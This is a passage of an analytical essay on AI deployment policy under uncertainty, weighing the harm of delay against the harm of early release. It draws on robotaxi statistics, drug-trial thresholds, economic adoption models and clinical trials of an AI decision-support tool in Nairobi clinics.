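In RAND's example, ordinary people could buy driverless cars in 2020. In 2026, Waymo, Tesla and Zoox together had fewer than 4,000 robotaxis in the United States, which has 285 million registered vehicles, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. The largest service provides more than 400,000 trips a week, according to *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026). Waymo's cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter, or roughly 6 of every 100,000 miles that Americans travel by road. S&P Global Mobility forecasts that autonomous vehicles will make up 0.5% of the American market by 2035.

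Strict safety rules are only one reason driverless cars have not reached the level of adoption in RAND's example. Ford and General Motors both gave up their driverless ventures after losing large sums, and 92% of American households already have a car. Adoption would have fallen short even if regulators had approved every application on the day it arrived.

Self-driving cars have become safer quickly. Kalra and Groves of RAND wrote that waiting would do about as well as early release only if cars improved rapidly without widespread use, which seemed implausible to them. Yet Waymo has only about 3,000 cars, and they already crash far less often than human drivers. Nobody yet knows whether they cause fewer deaths, which is what RAND's model measures, and the cars did learn on public roads with passengers aboard. Still, a small fleet seems to have been enough to improve the cars, which weakens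 the case for selling millions that are barely better than human drivers in order to improve them.

The harm a delay would cause today can be estimated from Waymo's recent pace of about 200 million miles a year. Human drivers would be involved in about two deaths over that distance at the national rate. Even if Waymo's cars never killed anyone, then, taking them all off the road for a year would lead to about two more deaths. By the company's own figures, it would also lead to about 40 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Those are good reasons not to ban the cars on a whim, but they are far smaller than the national toll that advocates quote. A surgeon quoted in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, for example, calls rapid expansion a "public health imperative" and cites more than 39,000 deaths a year.

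Most of the harm from waiting would come later, if holding back a small fleet of driverless cars now also holds back a large one. The amount of harm depends on what else happens in the meantime. Smith (2026) told the Senate in *Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* that Americans are dying because the country is careless about road safety in general, and not because it is careful about automated driving. Driving in the United States is twice as deadly as in Canada or Australia, and neither country achieved its lower death rate by using driverless cars. If American roads became as safe as Canada's, each year of delay would lead to about half as many deaths.

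But even if Smith is right, the harm from delay won't shrink until the country makes its roads safer. The cheaper measures would also take time. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, told The New Republic that a new safety feature, even a mandatory one, would take about 25 years to reach the whole fleet, because people keep their cars for so long.

### The two errors

A regulator deciding on uncertain evidence can mistakenly release a harmful system or withhold a good one. Statisticians call the equivalent mistakes in a drug trial Type I and Type II errors. For a given amount of evidence, reducing the chance of one increases the chance of the other. For example, a regulator who rejected every system would never release a harmful one but would withhold all the good ones.

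Some disputes that appear to be about data are partly about which error would be worse. Zipper cites researchers who don't think Waymo's record yet shows that its cars are safer than human drivers. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that the reduction in serious crashes is so large that saying "we don't know" is wrong. Both are partly right, because the evidence is strong for serious crashes but weak for deaths. Whether strong evidence on serious crashes is enough for release depends on how bad it would be to wrongly release the cars compared with wrongly holding them back.

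Drug regulators normally fix the probability of the first error, approving a useless drug. A trial compares patients who take a drug with patients who don't, and produces a score for how much better the treated patients did. By convention, the regulator sets the passing score so that only 2.5% of useless drugs would reach it by luck. The trial then includes enough patients to give a good drug a high chance of passing, often 80%. The 2.5% limit is the same for mild and fatal diseases.

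### Letting the threshold depend on the disease

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) chose the evidence threshold that would minimize the expected harm to patients. An earlier version with the same title (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) sets out the calculation.

The analysis measures both errors on the same scale, from 0 for full health to 1 for death. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects without helping them. The analysis sets this harm at 0.07 per patient, based on American data about injuries from medical treatment. Rejecting a good drug leaves patients with the disease, so this harm depends on how severe the disease is with existing treatments. It is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 0.05 for prostate cancer.

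They also counted the harm done by the trial. If the drug is useless, the patients who take it suffer its side effects. If it works, each extra patient lengthens the trial and delays the drug for everyone else. They assumed that a drug entering the trial has a 50% chance of working.

Let r be the harm of rejecting a good drug divided by the harm of approving a useless one, and let d be the average score of a drug that works. (A useless drug scores 0 on average.) The best passing score is then

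d/2 − ln(r)/d.

If the two errors are equally harmful, r is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the passing score is halfway between the average scores for useless and working drugs. For pancreatic cancer, r is about 10, and d is about 2.83 in a trial of the best size. This lowers the passing score from the halfway point of 1.42 to about 0.6. Roughly 28% of useless drugs would reach that score by luck.

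| Disease | Severity | Patients in each group | Acceptable chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

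These are the 2015 figures. In the 2019 version, the acceptable chance is 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The deadliest disease also has the smallest trial in the table, because each month of testing harms its patients more.

This research supports a looser FDA standard for pancreatic cancer, but it also suggests that the agency's usual standard is too lax for diabetes and prostate cancer. It therefore doesn't support a general case for faster approval, although FEE presents it as proof that the FDA's caution is killing people.

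If half the candidate drugs work, about 22% of those approved at a threshold of 27.9% would be useless. Patients with no other hope might well accept that. The threshold also depends heavily on the assumed chance that a drug works. If that chance were 60% instead of 50% for pancreatic cancer drugs, the acceptable chance of approving a useless one would rise to 51.2%. Drug regulators can base this assumption on how often similar drugs have succeeded. For a new kind of AI system there may be no such record, and a developer's optimism could raise the threshold substantially.

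Regulators have become more open to Bayesian methods, which use such starting probabilities. The FDA has long accepted them for medical devices, and *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026) comments on its recent draft guidance on using them for drugs. But a regulator that uses Bayesian methods must still decide how to weigh the two errors, and that decision determines whether deadlier diseases get a looser threshold.

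### The same reasoning for an AI system

Suppose that a hospital is considering a program that decides which emergency patients to treat first. If the program works, it prevents a quarter of the deaths among them. If it has a hidden flaw, it causes 5 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Let S be the number of lives saved per 1,000 if it works, D the number of extra deaths if it is flawed, and p the hospital's confidence that it works. Using the program reduces expected deaths if

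p × S > (1 − p) × D, or p > D/(S + D).

The table applies this to four invented hospitals. Each starts 20% confident that the program works. The last column shows how strong the test results would need to be for each hospital, measured by how much more likely those results would be if the program works than if it is flawed.

| Deaths per 1,000 patients now | Lives saved per 1,000 if the program works | Confidence required | Strength of evidence needed |
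|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 83% | 20 times likelier |
| 20 | 5 | 50% | 4 times likelier |
| 60 | 15 | 25% | 1.3 times likelier |
| 180 | 45 | 10% | none |

As existing harm rises, the required confidence falls from 83% to 10%. The deadliest hospital could use the program immediately, even though the program is probably flawed.

This depends on D staying the same in every row. Montazerhodjat and Lo made a similar assumption when they gave all drugs the same side effects. The assumption is reasonable for a drug whose side effects are unrelated to the disease, but often not for an AI system. A program that overlooks urgent cases does more harm where those cases are more often fatal. If the flaw raised deaths by a quarter, instead of adding 5 per 1,000, D would equal S in every row and each hospital would need 50% confidence. Severe existing harm lowers the standard of evidence only if the harm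 from a bad system doesn't grow along with it.

The table also compares only using the program now with never using it. Suppose the deadliest hospital could run the program for a month without acting on its output and learn for certain whether it works. Using it straight away saves an average of 0.2 × 45 − 0.8 × 5 = 5 lives per 1,000 patients. Using it only if it passes the test saves an average of 0.2 × 45 = 9. Testing first therefore loses an average of 5 lives per 1,000 patients treated during the month, then saves 4 more per 1,000 afterwards than immediate use would. If the number of patients is steady and the flaw would otherwise go unnoticed, the gain makes up for the loss within six weeks of the test ending.

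So waiting can be the better choice even when immediate release would save lives on average. This depends on how long the test takes, how much it would reveal, and how quickly the flaw would show up in use. A five-year test that settled little would not be worth the wait for this hospital.

### The precautionary principle

The arguments so far weigh harms by their probabilities, but the precautionary principle applies when nobody can state those probabilities with confidence. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty did not justify postponing cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage to the environment. The later Wingspread declaration went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. By that standard, the developer of an AI system would have to show that it is safe, without waiting for the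 public to show that it is dangerous.

According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the precautionary principle is "hopelessly vague" about how much precaution to take, and also incoherent. A rule that holds back a risky technology also creates risks, because people lose the technology's benefits. Sunstein suspects that the principle looks workable only because people notice new losses more than forgone benefits, and trust what is natural or familiar.

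This objection is especially strong where existing practice already does serious harm. Someone who applied the principle to an AI program that detects strokes would refuse to release it because it might miss some. They would have to reject the hospital's present practice on the same principle, since doctors also miss strokes.

Defenders of precaution reply that some harms are different in kind because nobody can undo or limit them. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) addresses the possibility that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Tokson argues that when a technology carries a meaningful risk of catastrophe and nobody can calculate the odds, policymakers should follow "maximin" and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein counts such cases among the hardest.

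Such cases are different because, in the hospital formula, the required confidence approaches 100% as D grows without limit, and no test can provide that. When D is finite, maximin can lead to strange choices. In the deadliest hospital, 180 of every 1,000 patients die now, 185 would die with a flawed program and 135 with a working one. Under maximin, the hospital would reject the program because it might cause those five extra deaths, even if it were 99% sure that the program worked. Tokson would not apply maximin there, since the rule is meant for catastrophes.

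Driverless taxis and diagnostic programs can seldom cause unlimited harm while few people are exposed to them, but the possible harm grows with their use. Phil Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, told Zipper that a bad software update could make a fleet deadly overnight. In a fleet of 3,000 cars that would be a tragedy, but if most of the country's 285 million vehicles received the same update, it could be a national disaster. Some slower harms are also hard to reverse, such as when a generation of doctors never learns a skill. The precautionary argument is therefore much stronger against rapid, universal adoption than against a small release that someone can stop.

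### Who estimates the cost of delay

Developers profit from release, so they have a reason to overstate the harm of waiting. In *Selling AI*, Bailey and Erickson (2019) argue that promoters present driverless cars as the only solution to road deaths, which distracts from other ways of preventing them. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman notes that some proponents call deployment a moral imperative. According to The New Republic, Waymo has withdrawn a claim that its technology was "already reducing traffic injuries and fatalities" and acknowledged that it lacked the data to support it.

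An interested party can still be right, and regulators are biased too. As FEE points out, a regulator gets blamed for the people a bad drug kills but hardly ever for those who die waiting for a good one. Neither side should therefore decide alone how much it matters to approve a bad drug or delay a good one. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients, doctors, company executives and others advise on this, while the FDA alone decides which drugs to approve, so that no single group can bias the result.

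The developer's interest is also a better reason than the precautionary principle for putting the burden of proof on the developer. The developer usually has the most data and can most easily produce more. A regulator can require the developer to supply the evidence but ask for less of it where existing harm is severe.

If a developer says delay will lead to deaths, it could be asked to estimate how many, counting only the use it plans. Minneapolis averages 17 fatal crashes a year. Suppose driverless taxis took over 1% of the city's driving and never had a fatal crash. Waiting a year for the information that council member Wonsley wanted would lead to 0.17 more fatal crashes on average, or about one for every six years of waiting. If crashes that cause serious injuries are included, each year of waiting would lead to between one and two more crashes.

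## Learning from use and whether deployment can be undone

Premise 4 is that limited use would reveal a hidden harm while there is still time to act on it. Some developers think nothing else can reveal it in time. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying of AI's risks that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn".

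Learning from use means finding out about a system's harms by deploying it, so more use brings more information. That information has little value unless someone can act on it, most simply by withdrawing the system. Deployment is reversible if the system can be withdrawn and the previous practice restored. Economists disagree about whether uncertainty is a reason to wait, largely because they make different assumptions about learning from use and reversibility.

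### If harms come to light with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a disastrous flaw. If it does, the flaw is discovered at a random date, and some of the sectors that have switched can't go back. The date doesn't depend on how many sectors have switched, so society would learn of the flaw just as fast if none had.

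On these assumptions, switching gradually is best. Each year without a disaster makes a flaw less likely, and if one does appear, the sectors that have waited can still avoid it. In the main example, the chance of a flaw starts at 20%, a flaw takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors using the technology then cannot switch back. The chance of a flaw falls to 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to 3% after 40. The best policy takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology's productivity grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one's.

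If growth is 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Fast growth also puts most of the technology's value in the distant future, so a short delay loses only a small part of that value.

The long wait also depends heavily on the assumption that the two technologies start out equally good. Early adopters therefore gain almost nothing, and under the model's formula no sector should switch for about the first 18 years in the slower-growth case. But a driverless car that avoids most serious crashes is much better than existing practice from the first day. If the new technology were twice as productive from the start and nothing else changed, under the formula about a quarter of the sectors would switch at once and the rest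 within 23 years. So even if time alone reveals harms, the case for delay is weaker where existing practice is bad.

Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption about learning as a simplification, arguing that people can gradually recognize many possible misuses of a technology before it is widespread. They concede that people might also learn from early adoption, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first.

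### If harms come to light only in use

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that people learn about AI's harms by using it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language summary of the dispute, gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use. If nobody learns anything during a pause, it only delays both the benefits and the discovery of the harms.

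Gans's model has two periods of equal length, and in each a regulator decides how widely people may use a new system. Full use for one period brings a benefit b. If the system is harmful, full use also does damage d, which is greater than b, so nobody would want a system they knew was harmful. At the start, the probability that the system is harmful is µ. The regulator gives the second period a weight of δ, a little below 1, because benefits now count for more than benefits later.

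Let x be the share of full use that the regulator allows in the first period. If the system is harmful, the regulator finds out by the end of that period with probability x, which ranges from 0 with no use to 1 with full use.

Without any learning, each period of full use is worth b − µd on average, so the regulator should allow it only if µ is at most b/d. Now suppose that use reveals harm and that the regulator can withdraw the system. If everyone uses it in the first period, that period is still worth b − µd. With probability µ the system then proves harmful, and the regulator withdraws it, so the second period is worth nothing. With probability 1 − µ it is harmless and brings b again. The total is

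b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b.

This is at least zero when (1 + δ)b ≥ µ(d + δb), or

µ ≤ (1 + δ)b/(d + δb).

Take b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. Without learning, the regulator should release the system only if µ is at most 0.25. With learning and withdrawal, the limit rises to 1.9/4.9, or 0.39. A system with a 35% chance of being harmful loses 0.4 on average in the first period, but the regulator expects to gain 0.585 in the second, because by then only a harmless system would still be in use. (Gans's 2024 conference draft prints the denominator as d − δb, which would give a limit of 0.61. That must be a slip, since at µ = 0.5 the total above is −0.55.)

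### If the regulator can't withdraw it

Suppose instead that whatever share of use begins in the first period has to continue. If no harm appears, the regulator extends the system to everyone. The expected total is then

(x + δ)(b − µd) + δµ(d − b)x(1 − x).

The first part is the value of using the system on a share x and then on everyone, without learning anything. The second part is the loss that learning prevents. The system is harmful with probability µ, the regulator discovers this with probability x, and the discovery spares the remaining share, 1 − x, a loss of d − b. Only people who have not yet started using the system can benefit from what the regulator learns from early users.

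The total is highest when

x = ½ + (b − µd)/(2δµ(d − b)).

With the same numbers and µ = 0.2, the best first step is about 69% of full use. Immediate full use is best only if µ is at most 0.15. Above about 0.29, the regulator should not start at all. (The draft's printed formulas differ here too, but these values follow from the quantity that it sets out to maximize.)

| Chance that the system is harmful | Best first step without learning | With learning, if reversible | With learning, if irreversible |
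|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | full use | full use | full use |
| 20% | full use | full use | 69% |
| 28% | none | full use | 42% |
| 35% | none | full use | none |
| 45% | none | none | none |

Gans compares adoption with and without learning in four cases. An optimist is someone who would release the system even without learning, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't. When harms appear only in use, learning is a reason to adopt sooner if deployment is reversible. If deployment is irreversible, the optimist should hold back and the pessimist may have a reason to start. When laboratory work can reveal the harms, learning doesn't change how much anyone should adopt in the first period if deployment is reversible. If deployment is irreversible, the optimist should delay, while the pessimist still adopts nothing at first.

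The last case can call for a complete halt. At µ = 0.2, an optimist facing an irreversible decision should wait for the laboratory's results if the laboratory has more than a 37% chance of finding the harm during the first period.

Being able to undo a release matters more when the period after the first is longer. A harm might show up in a month, while a system that passes could stay in use for years. If the second period counts nine times as much as the first, instead of equally, the limit for a reversible release rises from 0.39 to 0.77, and the limit for immediate full use of an irreversible one falls from 0.15 to 0.03.

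### Harms that need both use and time

Neither assumption about learning fits every harm. Gans expects laboratory learning to work for things that behave the same way outside the laboratory, such as drugs and building materials, and to work less well where people change their behavior in response. The medical evidence matches this. Researchers could find the weaknesses of Epic's first sepsis model using old records, but they could learn how AI affects doctors' habits only once doctors used it. A developer who cites Gans in favor of an early release therefore has to name a harm that depends on how people respond to the AI.

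*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator who learns both as use grows and as time passes, with some side effects becoming visible only after enough of both. Doctors' loss of skill would be one such side effect. If a doctor's habits take three months to change, using the AI in a thousand hospitals for a week would not reveal the loss.

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that nobody can reverse an increase in use, and that the company stands to gain more from success, or lose less from failure, than society does. They recommend that the regulator limit how fast use may grow and adjust the limit as evidence arrives. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. Such a company generally wants to expand faster than society would like, so if it stays below the limit, it has seen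 a reason for caution, and society benefits from that caution too. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) studied a simpler setting and reached a similar answer, a fixed tax combined with a hard quota.

A regulator can't work out from the proof what the limit should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that to democratic debate, along with who should set it.

### How much a small release can teach

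In Gans's model, if a tenth of the population uses a harmful system, the regulator has a one-in-ten chance of discovering the harm. This makes small releases pointless for a reversible system. Suppose the initial chance of harm, µ, is 0.3. A release to a tenth of the population does some harm, and a first period in which none is discovered lowers the chance only to 0.28, still above the 0.25 at which a regulator would expand use. Full use would be the better choice. Yet *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans's commentary for a general audience, recommends more small-scale experiments. These make sense if a release to a tenth of the population gives the regulator a better than one-in-ten chance of discovering harm.

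Guerreiro and colleagues build this into their model. If n people use a system in the first period, the probability of learning something about its harms is

(n/κ)^α,

where κ is the number of users at which learning becomes certain, and α is below 1. Suppose that κ is a million. If α is 0.5, then 10,000 users give a 10% chance of learning something and 250,000 give a 50% chance. If α is 0.1, the first 10,000 are enough for a 63% chance.

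This can change the decision. Suppose the earlier numbers still hold, with µ = 0.3, but a release to 1% of people has a 90% chance of revealing any harm.

| First step at µ = 0.3 | Expected total if reversible | Expected total if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| None, then or later | 0 | 0 |
| Full use | 0.43 | −0.38 |
| Use by 1%, then expand if no harm appears | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The small release is better than full use. Whether the regulator can undo the small release hardly matters, because it exposes so few people. It would be worth making even if the chance of harm were 70%. But at µ = 0.2, immediate full use is better if the system is reversible, because a small release delays most of a benefit that is probably real.

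Whether a release to 1% of people could reveal so much depends on how common the harm is. If a program seriously injures one patient in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one injury is about 1% among 100 patients, 10% among 1,000, 63% among 10,000 and 95% among 30,000. Testing on the first hundred patients therefore reveals almost nothing about an injury this rare. The chance at first grows roughly in proportion to the number of patients, as in Gans's model, and levels off only later. The formula used by Guerreiro and colleagues instead rises most steeply at the very start, which is why, in their model, some testing is always better than none when a system looks too risky to release in full.

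Still, 30,000 patients would be only 3% of a program's eventual million users, so a small release can often reveal most of what a full release would about injuries to individuals. But for harms that arise from scale, such as Waymo's backlog in the San Francisco blackout, κ may be close to the whole population.

A release also has to be set up so that people can learn from it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how businesses adopt AI, separates what a firm learns by running a system in production from what it learns in a pilot. Some production experience applies only to one fragile setup and becomes useless when the firm changes systems. A pilot that produces reusable tests and a clear picture of how the work is done can be valuable even if it stays small. The model concerns profits rather than injuries, but the distinction also applies to a hospital, which can learn to work around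 one program's quirks without learning whether the program harms patients.

### Developers who expect less harm

In the cases so far, a regulator makes every decision. In practice a company proposes the release, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the company is more optimistic than society about the harm and bears little or none of the harm done to other people. For both reasons, the company will test on more people than it should, or skip testing, and will sometimes keep selling a system after the evidence has turned against it.

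Economists usually recommend a tax in such cases. One kind charges the company afterwards for the harm it actually did, much as a court would. This works if the company and the regulator expect the same amount of harm. But suppose each user gains $10 from a system and pays the company that much. The regulator expects $12 of harm per user to other people, while the company expects only $4. The company expects to keep $6 per user after paying the tax, so it releases a system that the regulator expects to do more harm than good. Bankruptcy makes this worse, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

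The other kind of tax charges in advance for the harm the regulator expects. The regulator can use it to stop a bad system after testing, by taking all the revenue, but it fails during testing, when the regulator wants limited use. At any given tax rate, an optimistic company tests on more people than a pessimistic one, because it expects larger profits after the test. The right rate therefore depends on what each company believes, and the regulator can't simply ask, because companies would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

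Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should limit the number of users instead. In the first stage, the regulator either allows full release, if the expected harm is low enough, or sets a maximum number of users for a test. In the second stage, it looks at the results and either approves the system or orders its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the company believes, because every company in the model wants to test on at least as many people as the limit allows, and so tests on exactly that many.

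Companies sometimes limit a release on their own initiative. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about its risks first. Guerreiro and colleagues cite this as the kind of limited release their model predicts.

The case for limits is strong where the company and the regulator disagree a lot, or where nobody can trace a harm to its cause. Taxes and lawsuits do better where the two mostly agree and the company knows more than the regulator. The result also assumes that the regulator's view of the harm is correct. A regulator that is too fearful, as critics say the FDA is, would set the limit too low, and the policy would impose that mistake on everyone. Guerreiro and colleagues mention the reverse danger, that large companies might gain influence over the regulator and shape the rules to suit themselves.

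They treat an irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight. The regulator should then allow any system whose expected benefits exceed its expected harms and forbid the rest, and testing is useless. This goes too far, because a city that can't withdraw its first hundred driverless taxis can still decide, based on their record, not to allow a thousand more.

The model also covers harm to the users themselves. People who recognize such harm will pay less for the system, which gives the company a reason to reduce the harm. People who don't will pay full price, which widens the gap between what the company does and what would be best for society. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of people who let a language model do their thinking and overlook the effect on their memory. A chatbot that keeps lonely people talking at the expense of their other relationships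 could also harm them without their noticing.

### When nobody notices the harm

In Gans's model, full use is certain to reveal harm. Real use often isn't, as the inconclusive count of deaths involving Waymo's cars shows.

The reversible limit is easy to adjust for this. Let q be the probability that, if the system is harmful, someone both notices the harm and manages to withdraw the system before the second period. Full use is then justified if

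µ ≤ (1 + δ)b/((1 + δ)d − δq(d − b)).

| Chance that harm is noticed and undone (q) | Highest acceptable chance that the system is harmful (µ) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.39 |
| 75% | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.30 |
| 25% | 0.27 |
| 0% | 0.25 |

The probability q is the chance of noticing a problem multiplied by the chance of then withdrawing the system. If each is 70%, q is 49%, and more than half of the extra room that learning provided is lost. A developer who wants credit for learning from use should have to show that both are likely.

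The same problem affects how to interpret a period with no reported harm. Gans, like Acemoglu and Lensman, treats such a period as evidence of safety. It is, but the evidence is stronger when harm was more likely to be detected. Suppose µ, the probability that the system is harmful, is 0.3. If a harmful system would have had a 90% chance of being detected within a year, a year with no reported harm lowers µ to 0.04. If the chance was 10%, µ falls only to 0.28. When a hospital doesn't follow up its patients, a lack of reported harm there is almost no evidence that the system is safe.

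Slow harms have the same effect. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a flaw is equally likely to be discovered in any year, so five years without discovering one lower the probability that it exists from 20% to 16%. If the flaw could not be discovered in the first ten years, the same five years would leave the probability at 20%. The company may also be the only one that knows about a harm. If it is not fully truthful, as California concluded about Cruise, the regulator will not learn of the harm.

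Gans assumes that a harmless system never appears harmful. If a harmless system had a 20% chance of causing a false alarm that led the regulator to withdraw it, the limit for a reversible release would fall slightly, from 0.39 to 0.36. Better evidence is therefore worth having even after an alarm.

### What makes withdrawal hard

Some withdrawals go smoothly because existing practice is still in place, as when the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts and General Motors closed Cruise. Gans treats reversibility as all or nothing, and Acemoglu and Lensman give it a fixed probability. But reversibility probably declines as use spreads and continues, so the use that produces information also makes that information harder to act on.

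Deployment can be hard to undo partly because doctors may lose skill while using AI. If AI caused the drop in detection at the Polish colonoscopy centers, switching it off would not have restored the doctors' old performance, and by then they found more adenomas with AI than without it. A hospital in that position would help its next patients by keeping the AI on, even if it should never have introduced it.

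Three recent economic models describe how a whole workforce could end up in this position. In Cai (2026), *The AI Skill Trap*, AI makes workers more productive immediately but may slow the growth of their skills, and the economy can end up with a low-skilled group that depends completely on AI. Afrouzi and Blanco (2026) find that cheaper automation can cause a lasting skill shortage in an economy where people learn little on the job, but helps one where they learn a lot. In the third model, by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, public knowledge collapses below a tipping point. According to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, the policy that follows from the model is a temporary moratorium on AI agents to rebuild that knowledge, then a permanent cap on AI accuracy.

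These results follow from the models' assumptions and are not evidence that this is happening in hospitals. But if there is a tipping point, a regulator who waits for clear evidence of lost skill may be unable to restore it by withdrawing the AI.

People and institutions also come to depend on a system in ways that have little to do with skill. The hospitals that tested Epic's new sepsis model could not go without alerts even for a study. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that students learn less with them. Gans similarly argues that regulators have no simple answer to worries about social media and children's mental health because the platforms are so widely used.

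Deployment can also become hard to undo because the alternative has disappeared. If driverless taxis took over most of a city's rides, people who now drive for Uber and Lyft would find other work, and a regulator who suspended the service would leave many passengers stranded. Gans worries that when nearly all research money goes into one type of AI, there may be no safer type to switch to once its harms appear. Gans's example is nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of reactor and later designs followed the same path. Public funding for less popular approaches would help keep alternatives available.

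Companies have a commercial reason to keep a system in use even when withdrawing it is technically easy. A company loses all its revenue from a system it withdraws but suffers only part of the harm from one it keeps. Acemoglu and Lensman had to assume that companies suffer enough of the harm to switch back to the old technology whenever they can, and they note that otherwise some would keep using the new one after a disaster. A company that pauses may also lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. A promise to withdraw is therefore more believable when someone other than the company can enforce it.

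Fields differ in how quickly these obstacles build up. Today's few thousand driverless taxis could stop tonight without much disruption, and most passengers would still know how to drive. Doctors' habits, by contrast, may change within months. Gans recommends changing institutions and infrastructure so that AI adoption is easier to reverse. A hospital could, for example, have doctors work without the AI on some days to preserve their skill.

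## When the alternative is no care

A hospital that withdraws an AI system can return to existing practice, but some people have only an overstretched clinic, a waiting list or no care at all. The argument for early deployment looks strongest for them. Almost any system seems likely to be better than no care, which would make premise 2 true. Every month of further testing is also another month without help for these people.

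### A second opinion in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship but is not a doctor. In January 2025 Penda introduced a new version of AI Consult, a tool that sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model during the visit. A green mark means the model found nothing of concern, and a yellow one comes with advice. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can ignore the advice.

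*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool. Penda had randomly given it to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, and the two groups handled almost 40,000 visits in under three months. A panel of 108 doctors reviewed 5,666 of these visits, picked at random. They read the notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool, and scored each visit from 1 to 5 on history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

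After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 10% fewer in tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. These figures imply that clinicians made treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. In the first month, when Penda had trained clinicians but not yet coached them to act on the alerts, those with the tool made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could be due to chance.

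However, the doctors judged care from written notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, which can make the same care look better. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Two doctors who rated the same visit also agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. In the group with the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients never answered. Patients' later behavior is also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who reviewers judged had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who got only appropriate ones, perhaps because they had received the drugs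 they wanted. OpenAI funded the study, and several OpenAI employees were among its authors.

AI Consult also ran for clinicians without access, but its output was hidden from them. This kind of parallel running can withhold good advice as well as bad. One of these clinicians' patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after the hidden tool had raised several red alerts calling for a closer examination. However, the hidden tool's first response was red in 45% to 50% of all visits, so a red alert before a death is weak evidence that the tool had detected something unusual. In the group with access, an infant for whom the tool had recommended oxygen died early in the rollout, when red alerts did not appear reliably on the screen.

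### What happened to the patients

A later trial followed the patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Callers phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and six Kenyan family doctors then decided whether treatment had failed. Neither the callers nor the doctors knew which group a patient was in. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

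Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the true figure could plausibly range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, one of which had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant, but this description leaves out that the tool's group had slightly more failures before adjustment.

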